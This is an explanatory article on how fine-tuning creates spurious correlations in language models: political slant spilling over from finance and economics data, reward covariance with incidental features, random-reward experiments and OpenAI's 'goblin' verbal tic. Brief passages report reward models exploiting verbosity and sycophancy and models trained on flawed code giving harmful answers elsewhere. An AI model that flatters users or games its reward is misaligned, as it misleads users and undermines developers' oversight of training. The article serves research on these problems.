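# Spurious correlations in fine-tuning: how training on one task shifts behaviour on unrelated topics

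## What makes a correlation in fine-tuning spurious

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering questions about mortgages. The examples nearly always have other features in common besides the job. One kind of person may have written them all, in one tone and from one political position. The model can learn these features along with the job, and then show them on subjects the examples never covered. In fine-tuning, a spurious correlation is a link between what the developers want to teach and a feature that accompanies it because of how they made the data or the reward. The link need not hold elsewhere.

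### How training changes a language model

A language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it outputs George W. Bush followed by a jumble of loosely related web text.

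Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on different data. The data consists of questions paired with answers that the developers want the model to imitate, and each training step raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. Some of these tokens carry the substance of the answer and others only its tone, but the training procedure does not mark which are which.

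In preference training, a person or another model marks which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model's weights directly from these pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An older method first trains a reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, each receives a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-reward answers more likely. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the result of a sum is right.

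Reinforcement learning can push a model a long way from where it began, so developers usually hold it back. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. Lambert writes the quantity to maximise as

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

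where β sets the price of moving. The KL divergence averages, over answers that the trained model writes, the logarithm of the trained model's probability minus that of the reference model's. Take a prompt with two possible answers to which the reference model gives 0.5 each, and suppose training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.1 the move costs 0.037. It shifts 0.4 of the probability to the better answer, so it pays only if that answer earns at least 0.09 more reward than the other. Training normally computes this penalty on the training prompts, which means that it puts no direct price on a change of behaviour anywhere else.

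Many fine-tuning experiments also restrict how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two narrow trainable matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-16 correction to it has only 32,000 trainable numbers and can change the matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions.

### Financial advice with a political slant

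Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, built a training set from Reddit discussions of personal finance. They had GPT-4o classify each document's political lean, then kept all 2,385 right-leaning documents and added 1,022 neutral ones. The resulting set was about 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral, with no left-leaning documents. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on this set. Its probability of giving a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473 on political prompts about subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control.

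The target behaviour is what the training is meant to teach, which here is good financial advice. The slant is a correlate, a feature that accompanies the target behaviour or a high reward in training but isn't needed for the task. The rise of 0.137 on political prompts is spillover, a change in behaviour on topics or prompts outside the training set. Scope is the range of prompts on which a learned behaviour appears. A slant that appears only in answers about tax has a narrower scope than one that also appears in answers about gun control.

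Every document in the finance set is financial advice, so the set alone can't show whether a right-leaning slant is more common in financial advice than in other text. The comparison is easier to see in preference data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes question-answering data in which 90% of the better answers contain an irrelevant date such as 1947 and none of the worse answers do. Over 1,000 such pairs, choosing the answer with a date gets 900 right, and guessing on the other 100 brings the total to about 950, without using the question. For the finance set, the comparison is with the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The training set pairs financial advice with a right-leaning slant more often than that model would predict. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make this mismatch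 part of their definition, in which a feature is spurious if it is roughly independent of the task under the pretrained model.

A correlation can be spurious without doing harm. When Shuieh and colleagues raised the share of contaminated examples from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell on some tasks but stayed level or rose slightly on others.

### The common cause

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other and the pattern comes from chance or from a third variable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon, so they rise and fall together, but holding back the tides would not change how bright the night is.

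In the finance example, the selection of documents is the common cause, as the moon was in the earlier example. The decision about which documents to keep brought in both the material on mortgages and pensions and the right-leaning slant. Sound financial advice and right-leaning views don't cause each other, but the model is trained on them together because each training step computes a single update from the whole text of an example. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram in which the curator's intent affects both the task and the character the examples are written in, and both affect the fine-tuned model.

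Deliberate selection is only one way to produce such a link. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also point to unbalanced groups, where one combination of label and feature is so common that the exceptions have little influence, and to sampling noise, where a small sample contains a pattern that the wider population lacks. They add that limited data often fit several rules equally well. These problems are all relevant to fine-tuning, where datasets of 50 to 200 examples are common.

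### Links in the data and links from pretraining

A slanted finance dataset can explain why a model's financial advice leans right. It explains less clearly why the model's views on gun control do too, unless the Reddit threads also discussed politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ruled out such off-topic content as the cause in their own experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and used keyword filters and manual review to confirm that the text stayed on economics. The model still moved rightward on criminal justice and several other subjects absent from the data.

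Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about economics can make a model's answers about crime lean right only if two correlations exist. The first is in the fine-tuning data, where the answers to economics questions lean right. The second is between right-leaning views on the economy and right-leaning views on crime. No fine-tuning example mentions crime, so the model must have learned that correlation in pretraining. People who write about both subjects tend to lean the same way on each, and a model that predicts their text well will learn the pattern.

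Some evidence for this second source comes from prompting. Graham and colleagues placed five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and found that its answers often shifted in the same direction as they later did under fine-tuning, though the shift was much smaller on subjects other than economics. Because prompting changes no weights, the associations were to some extent already in the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training documents and those of the models trained on them. In the OLMo 3 family, the correlation was already 0.91 for the base model and rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. These correlations have wide confidence intervals and cannot establish that the documents caused the stances, but they are consistent with models acquiring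 most of their political structure in pretraining.

In some experiments, the fine-tuning data contain no politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to favour coastal sports teams and another to favour southern ones, then asked both to rate their agreement on nine pre-registered political questions. Both models' answers shifted from the original model's. The likely source is pretraining, since regional loyalties and political views go together in a good deal of writing, but this is conjecture because Terry found no clear reason for the particular shifts.

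The second source also shows a gap in the definition that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use. They count a feature as spurious only if it is independent of the task under the pretrained model, which excludes any association the model had already learned, even one the task doesn't need.

### Three tests

A shift in behaviour after fine-tuning deserves the name spurious if it passes three tests.

1. The task can be done without the correlate.
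2. The link between them comes from how someone collected the data or designed the reward.
3. The shift disappears when the correlate varies and the task stays fixed.

The finance example passes the first test because 1,022 of its documents give financial advice with no slant. It passes the second because the researchers built the skew by hand. Whether it passes the third is unclear. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained no left-leaning or balanced version of the finance model, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have drifted if trained on Reddit finance threads whatever their politics. They do have indirect evidence, since blocking one suspect direction in the weight updates cut the drift by more than half.

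Graham and colleagues compared models trained on the same 200 economics questions, answered from the right, from the left or in a balanced way. Another language model then scored the political lean of the trained models' answers on other subjects. Right-leaning training moved the average score by −0.19 and left-leaning training by +0.17, where negative numbers mean rightward. If economics as a subject were responsible, these two models should have moved in the same direction, so the 0.36 difference between them is due to the correlate, the political slant of the training answers.

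Their balanced models complicate the third test because they too ended up somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-coded implications relative to that model. The original may instead have leaned left, as language models typically do, so that any even-handed data would pull it to the right. In either case, requiring the shift to disappear is too strict for a real experiment. The test can still measure how much the shift differs between versions of the data that share a task but differ in the correlate, and that difference is the part of the shift to call spurious.

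In a second comparison of this kind, models trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on the same flawed code, but with it presented as teaching material, did not give such answers.

### Forgetting, transfer and real dependence

Fine-tuning changes behaviour outside the training set for other reasons too, and the remedies differ.

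Forgetting is the loss of something the model could do before. Lambert recounts an experiment in which a model learned to navigate city streets from instructions in absolute directions such as north and east. Tested afterwards with left and right, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning fell from 80.8% of steps correct to 1.3%. Forgetting of this sort should lower ability, and its effect should not reverse when the political slant of the data does. The economics models of Graham and colleagues do not fit that description. They moved in opposite directions, their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, and their answers to neutral questions on topics such as jigsaw puzzles hardly changed.

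Other cases are less clear. A model that the same researchers trained on pseudoscientific answers about food safety became far more credulous on almost every subject, but it also lost 16.2 points on GSM8K, so part of the change may be a general loss of ability. The same may be true of the finance model, which picked up the slant while its score for the substance of its financial advice fell from 1.69 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 5.

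Useful transfer is a change outside the training topics that the developers would welcome. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise scores on a range of other reasoning tests, because the model learns to write out its reasoning step by step, which helps on many tasks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives an example closer to politics. The experiment fine-tuned a model to match how people answered survey questions on one topic, then measured how far its spread of answers lay from the human one on other topics. The distance shrank in all but one of the combinations. The target behaviour was matching human opinion, and it extended beyond the training topic. A gain like this should remain when some incidental feature of the survey data changes.

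Two topics are really dependent when an answer on one bears logically or factually on the other. For example, a model that learns of a new retirement age should change its pension advice. Some of the survey results may also reflect real dependence. Training on questions about COVID brought one of the largest improvements on questions about trust, and what people think of a pandemic may well depend on whom they trust.

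### Scientific truth and climate policy

The definition is hardest to apply when a shift depends partly on the training task and is partly accidental. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer scientific questions truthfully, and it then speaks more favourably of strict limits on carbon emissions. The same problem could arise when training a reward model to prefer true statements. Emissions warm the planet, which is a reason to limit them, but this fact does not settle how strict the limits should be, who should pay, or whether a tax would work better than a ban. A model can be right about the physics and take any of several positions on these questions, so the shift partly passes the first test.

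The third test can show how much of the shift is spurious. For example, a model might back strict limits in 50 of 100 answers before training, and in 70 after training on truthful answers written only by supporters of such limits. If it backs them in 58 after training on the same facts written up by equal numbers of supporters and opponents, then 12 points of the 20-point shift depend on who wrote the answers and are spurious.

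The facts may not explain the other 8. Balancing the authors breaks the link in the fine-tuning data, but it does not change what the model learned in pretraining, where scientific prose may already go with one side of the climate debate. A further run could test this by training the model on true statements about an unrelated subject, such as the chemistry of metals. If support for emission limits still rose, the facts about climate could not be the reason.

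Graham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they wrote accurate answers about food safety in two styles, one plainly scientific and one in the voice of a wellness magazine. The wellness version raised the model's credulity about health by 0.49, and the plain version did not. Both versions contained the same facts, so the style must account for the difference. The wellness version also raised credulity about architecture by 0.55, although food safety has no bearing on architecture. The spurious correlation is easier to see in their economics models. Some of the shift on environmental regulation could be real dependence, because a general distrust of state intervention gives some reason to oppose such regulation. But no such reason can explain why the right-leaning models also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road.

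How much of a mixed shift counts as spurious depends on what the developers wanted. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on the subject that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 used causal criteria to judge spuriousness. The rest used criteria that depend on someone's purpose: whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm. For example, a school that wants a science tutor has reason to treat any new enthusiasm for carbon taxes as a defect because it is irrelevant to the task, whereas a campaign group training an advocate would want that enthusiasm.

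## How reward strengthens what merely accompanies success

In the finance and economics experiments, the model picked up the slant in the answers that researchers chose for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developers only score them. Training can still strengthen features that merely accompany success, because the score applies to the whole answer, including parts that did not help earn it.

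### One reward for every token

Suppose a model explains compound interest in 150 tokens and earns a reward of 1 because the explanation is correct. The answer also opens with a greeting and compares the interest to a goblin hoarding coins. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, that direction is the average over the model's answers of

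r(y) × [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …].

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a token given the preceding text, and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. The sum has one term per token because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The reward r(y) is outside the brackets, so it multiplies every term by the same amount, whether the token is part of the arithmetic or the word "goblin".

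Much recent work on mathematics uses a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

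If a token appears equally often in good and bad answers, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, and the changes cancel. A token that appears more often in good answers gets a net increase, whether or not it helped to make them good. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of an agent that earns reward only by reaching a goal. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Its author later withdrew a stronger claim, that policy-gradient training reinforces whichever computations came before the reward. The update makes certain outputs more likely in certain situations, and different changes inside the model could have that effect. An update that makes "goblin" more likely might affect only that word, all metaphors or a whole playful style.

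### The covariance between a feature and the reward

The net push has a simple formula. Take one prompt, and suppose that a training step multiplies the probability of each possible answer by exp(ηr), where r is the answer's reward and η is the size of the step. It then divides all the probabilities by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Chen and colleagues use an update of this form for individual tokens. Let f be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if the answer contains a creature metaphor and 0 if it doesn't. Writing E for the average over answers before the step, the average of f after the step is

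E[f exp(ηr)] / E[exp(ηr)].

For small η, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, so the fraction is close to (E[f] + ηE[fr]) / (1 + ηE[r]). Dropping terms in η² and higher leaves

E[f] + η(E[fr] − E[f]E[r]) = E[f] + η Cov(f, r).

The feature therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. This covariance is positive if answers with the feature get more reward than average and negative if they get less, whether or not the feature caused the reward.

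This update is idealised because it lets the probability of each answer move freely, whereas in a real model all answers depend on the same weights. But it gives exactly the result that training with a KL penalty would reach if it found the best trade-off between reward and divergence. The probabilities that maximise expected reward minus β times the divergence are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. So η corresponds to 1/β, and a β of 0.1 to an η of 10.

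### Creature metaphors in playful answers

Suppose that 4% of a model's answers to some prompt are playful and contain a creature metaphor, 36% are playful without one, and 60% are dry. Playful answers earn a reward of 1 and dry answers earn 0. The metaphor itself adds nothing to the reward. Its covariance with the reward is 0.04 − 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.024, so a small step of η = 0.1 raises the metaphor's frequency from 4% to about 4.24%. For a step of η = 1, the full formula gives the following:

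| Kind of answer | Reward | Share before | Share × exp(reward) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a creature metaphor | 1 | 4% | 0.109 | 6.4% |
| Playful, without one | 1 | 36% | 0.979 | 58.0% |
| Dry | 0 | 60% | 0.600 | 35.6% |

The last column divides each entry in the previous column by that column's total, 1.687. The metaphor's share has grown by more than half, even though the metaphor contributed nothing to the reward.

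With larger steps, the share of answers containing a creature metaphor reaches 8.3% at η = 2 and 9.9% at η = 5, but it can never pass 10%, which is 2.5 times its starting value. One playful answer in ten contained a creature at the start, and the reward multiplies the probability of every playful answer by the same factor, so the proportion is still one in ten when the dry answers have almost disappeared. The red object, by contrast, can become as common as the goal itself, because it is present exactly when the agent earns the reward.

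The metaphor can pass 10% if the reward favours it directly. Suppose the scorer gives playful answers a reward of 1.2 if they contain a creature and 1 if they don't. The metaphor then reaches 7.8% at η = 1, 23% at η = 5 and 45% at η = 10. The bonus is small compared with the reward for playfulness, but it distinguishes the metaphor from other playful answers, so it keeps raising the metaphor's share after the dry answers have disappeared.

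The other route is recycling, in which developers collect a model's better answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning of the same model or its successor, as they often do. If they took a representative sample of the playful answers, the new model would learn to use creatures in 10% of its own. But if an answer with a creature is twice as likely to be collected, the odds of a creature double in each round, and the share of playful answers with one rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. Recycling can also spread the habit to other contexts. If a system prompt asked for a playful answer and the answer is saved without that prompt, it becomes an example of how to answer when nobody has asked for playfulness.

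The 10% limit is less firm in a real network, where an update that reinforces playfulness may change the frequency of creature metaphors by more or less than their share. A KL penalty helps keep equally rewarded answers in the reference model's proportions, but developers don't always use one, and Chen and colleagues set theirs to zero. Ending the reward for playfulness would not undo the change, because with zero covariance, further training isn't expected to make the metaphors more or less common.

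### Topics in the prompt and topics in the answer

Only the covariance within a single prompt matters, because training changes the model's answers but not the questions it is asked. Suppose half of the training prompts are about fantasy games, where every answer gets a reward of 0.9 and a fifth of the answers mention a creature. The other half are about tax, where every answer gets 0.3 and none mentions a creature. Across all answers, mentioning a creature and reward have a covariance of 0.03, which is more than in the worked example. Yet on average, training doesn't push the model towards mentioning creatures, because answers about games get the same reward with or without one, and training can't change how many prompts are about games.

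If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward c, the expected update is c times the average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's answers. That average equals the gradient of the sum of all the answers' probabilities. The sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A topic with uniformly high or uniformly low reward therefore teaches the model nothing on average.

The model chooses some topics itself. A model writing a bedtime story can choose a dragon or a lost glove, and a model explaining a rise in prices can focus on government spending or company profits. Such a topic is a feature of the answer, so training will make it more common if it has a positive covariance with the reward. For example, a reward for confident answers would also strengthen a political position if the model happened to state that position more confidently than its alternatives.

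### Chance companions in small samples

Training estimates the expected update from only a few answers per prompt, so a useless feature can easily appear in rewarded answers by chance. Suppose that one answer in each group of 16 contains a creature, that half of the answers are rewarded, and that creatures have no effect on which half. Over 100 such groups, the answer with the creature should be rewarded about 50 times. But there is about a 3% chance that it will be rewarded 60 times or more, and the updates would then clearly favour creatures on balance.

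That is a small risk for one feature, but answers have many features, including names, openings, examples and opinions. Among 1,000 features as common as the creature, about 28 would reach 60 or more by luck. With 1,000 groups instead of 100, an equally lopsided split would almost never occur, so features that accompany success by chance matter most when there is little data.

Even a constant positive reward can reinforce incidental features if the training method does not subtract the mean reward. Each update then pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and the features of whichever answers were sampled become more common. GRPO avoids this problem because equal rewards within a group give advantages of zero.

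### Training on random rewards

If a coin toss decides each reward, the reward has no real covariance with any feature of the answers, so the expected change in every feature is zero under the idealised update. Several research groups have tested what happens in practice.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using GRPO and giving each answer a reward of 1 at random, with probability one half. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong result raised it by 24.1. When the chance of a reward was zero, so that every answer earned the same, nothing changed. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

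Much of the gain coincided with an increase in what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its answer although it cannot run it. Before training, 65% of answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%, which could well have led to more correct answers. Forcing the model to begin its answer by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

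When training rewarded correct answers, the frequency of code reasoning changed roughly as its covariance with correctness would suggest. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B the covariance was positive, about 0.07, and code became more common early in training, then less common as the model's answers in ordinary language improved. In Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative, answers with code were correct less often than answers without it (39.9% against 61.5%), and code became rarer. These accuracies pool many problems, and the model may use code more on easy ones, so they only approximate the covariance within a prompt. Covariance with correctness doesn't explain why code also became more common when the rewards were random.

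Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. GRPO limits how far the updates from one batch of answers can keep raising a token's probability, commonly to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can rise to 60% before it reaches the limit, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this biases random updates towards what the model already does often. When they removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but presented clipping bias as the explanation more confidently in the February 2026 revision.

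Chen and colleagues doubt this. When they trained the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. They also found gains in a Llama model that had been strengthened by imitating a better reasoner, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

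They propose instead that random rewards harm stronger models less. If n answers in a group of G are correct, random rewards misdirect on average n(G − n)/G units of credit that should have gone to the correct answers. This is 4 units when 8 of 16 answers are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect reward would have given the correct answers the same total credit, so the average push towards them under random rewards is zero, however strong the model is. The argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less in training, but not, on its own, why they improve.

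Another explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newly released set of problems, neither model could do this at all. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains from random rewards on MATH-500, then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where memory couldn't help. On those problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

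Part of the gain may also come from low starting scores. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format reduced the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so much of the apparent improvement came from getting used to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues' paper, with official or standardised test results. Most of the seven had understated how well the models did before training, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one when properly tested. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found a slight gain on LiveMathBench, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which again suggests that it was adapting to a format.

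Memorised tests and low starting scores don't easily explain the results of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used synthetic arithmetic. The researchers took two versions of one OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, when training had moved on to selected, more task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. What the model had learned before reinforcement learning therefore affected how much it improved, even with identical answers and rewards.

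The runs also varied widely. The later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs with answers written by the earlier version, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. One would expect this if random updates sometimes strengthen a useful habit by chance. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run passed 23%. The 80.0% and 68.5% results are the best of many runs, so they show how much a model can gain by chance. The averages are a better guide to what random rewards usually do.

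A survey of noisy rewards, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the cause unsettled because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The disagreement over accuracy does not change the observation that code reasoning rose by 30 points in training whose rewards had nothing to do with code. The growth of a habit during reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the reward favoured it. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a control. These runs would also help distinguish habits that the reward strengthened from habits that grew for other reasons.

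### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case in a commercial product concerns creature metaphors. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include both words in a check of verbal tics. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

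Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor who uses language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

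A prompt that calls for playfulness may lead a model to mention goblins even without special training, so OpenAI also looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

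OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards for creature metaphors. Its audit shows a positive covariance in most datasets, and it compares answers to the same task, which avoids confusing the prompt's topic with the answer's content. But the audit doesn't separate a reward for creatures from a reward for playfulness. In the worked example, answers with a creature earn 1 on average and answers without one earn 0.375, although the metaphor itself earns nothing. To show that the reward favoured goblins directly, OpenAI would have to compare equally playful answers with and without goblins, and the post reports no such comparison.

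Press coverage suggests that playfulness alone doesn't explain the rise in goblin mentions. Charter97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881.4%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If goblins appeared only in playful answers, and in a fixed share of them, at most 2.5% of answers could have been playful before the rise. That is hard to believe when the model's instructions called for playfulness. A direct reward for goblin mentions or training on recycled outputs seems more likely, although the figure compares two separate releases rather than stages of a single training run.

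Mentions of goblins also increased outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. If they had gone from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, for example, they would have gone from about 0.01% to 0.04% without it. The idealised update can't produce this, because it treats each prompt separately and answers without the Nerdy prompt didn't receive the reward. A real model uses the same weights for both, so an update on one can change the other.

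OpenAI thinks that training the model on its own outputs then strengthened the habit. Training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained the creature words, and the model began to write them more often. Some of its outputs were used in supervised fine-tuning, which made it even more likely to use the words. A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

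OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, but OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the personality. Removing the personality's prompt, which accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, would reduce them immediately, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

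GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The public first learned of the instruction when OpenAI put the system prompt on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared there twice. OpenAI also published a command that removes it, for users who want the creature references.

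OpenAI's post gives percentage increases but not the number of responses that contained a goblin. Antena 3's *ChatGPT nu mai are voie să vorbească despre goblini, porumbei sau ratoni*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, notes that such increases may still amount to few responses overall. OpenAI also did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would show how many goblins the model would have produced anyway. The parallel rise outside the Nerdy condition is consistent with transfer from that reward, but another reward or a change in the data could have raised both rates together.

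The source of GPT-5.5's goblin references is especially hard to identify. They may have come from recycled answers, from the Nerdy reward if it was still in use when the model's training began, or from something inherited from earlier models. Training one copy with the creature examples in its fine-tuning data and another without them would show how much recycling contributed, but the post describes no such experiment. OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin rates for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the later models that removing the reward and filtering the data could have affected from the start.

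## Why correct labels and more data do not remove correlates

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward that favoured creature words, but preference training can pick up a correlate even when rewards are accurate and data is plentiful. Suppose annotators always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is usually longer. Every label is correct, yet a model that prefers long answers will agree with most of them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit.

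Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that no amount of data from the same source will remove spurious correlates. Their theorem holds only under certain conditions, but these are common in practice.

### Scoring answers by a weighted sum

Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified language model that scores each answer with a weighted sum of its features. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. Causal features, such as accuracy, determine how good the answer is, while spurious features, such as length, don't affect quality but may correlate with it in the training data. The same weights apply to every prompt, so a preference for long answers learned from questions about mortgages would also affect answers about gun control.

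For each pair, let Δ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let w be the change in the weights since the start of training. The DPO loss on the pair is

−log σ(β w·Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here β is again the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β w·Δ is the margin by which the trained model prefers the winner. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. The loss depends only on the total margin, so a margin from length lowers it as much as an equal margin from accuracy.

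A training step moves the weights along Δ with strength β(1 − σ(margin)). All margins start at zero, so every pair has strength β/2 and the average update is β/2 times the average Δ. If winners are longer than losers on average, the first step increases the weight on length.

### The two routes to a spurious weight

Later steps could in principle remove that weight. To find out where training settles, Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small and replace σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. Let c and s be the winner's advantage over the loser in one causal and one spurious feature. Setting the average push to zero then gives

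w_s = (2/β) × (E[c²]E[s] − E[cs]E[c]) / (E[c²]E[s²] − E[cs]²).

A spurious feature gains weight in two ways, which correspond to the two terms in the numerator. The first is through a mean difference in that feature between winners and losers, E[s]. The second, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is through the correlation between the spurious and causal features, E[cs].

For example, suppose the winner is more accurate than the loser by 1 point in half of the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. At both gap sizes, the winner is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in 10%. The averages are E[c] = 2, E[s] = 0.8, E[c²] = 5, E[s²] = 1 and E[cs] = 1.6. The numerator is 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 and the denominator is 2.44. With β = 2, length gets a weight of 0.33, and the matching formula gives accuracy a weight of 0.30. All the labels are correct, and the averages are exact, as they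 would be with unlimited data.

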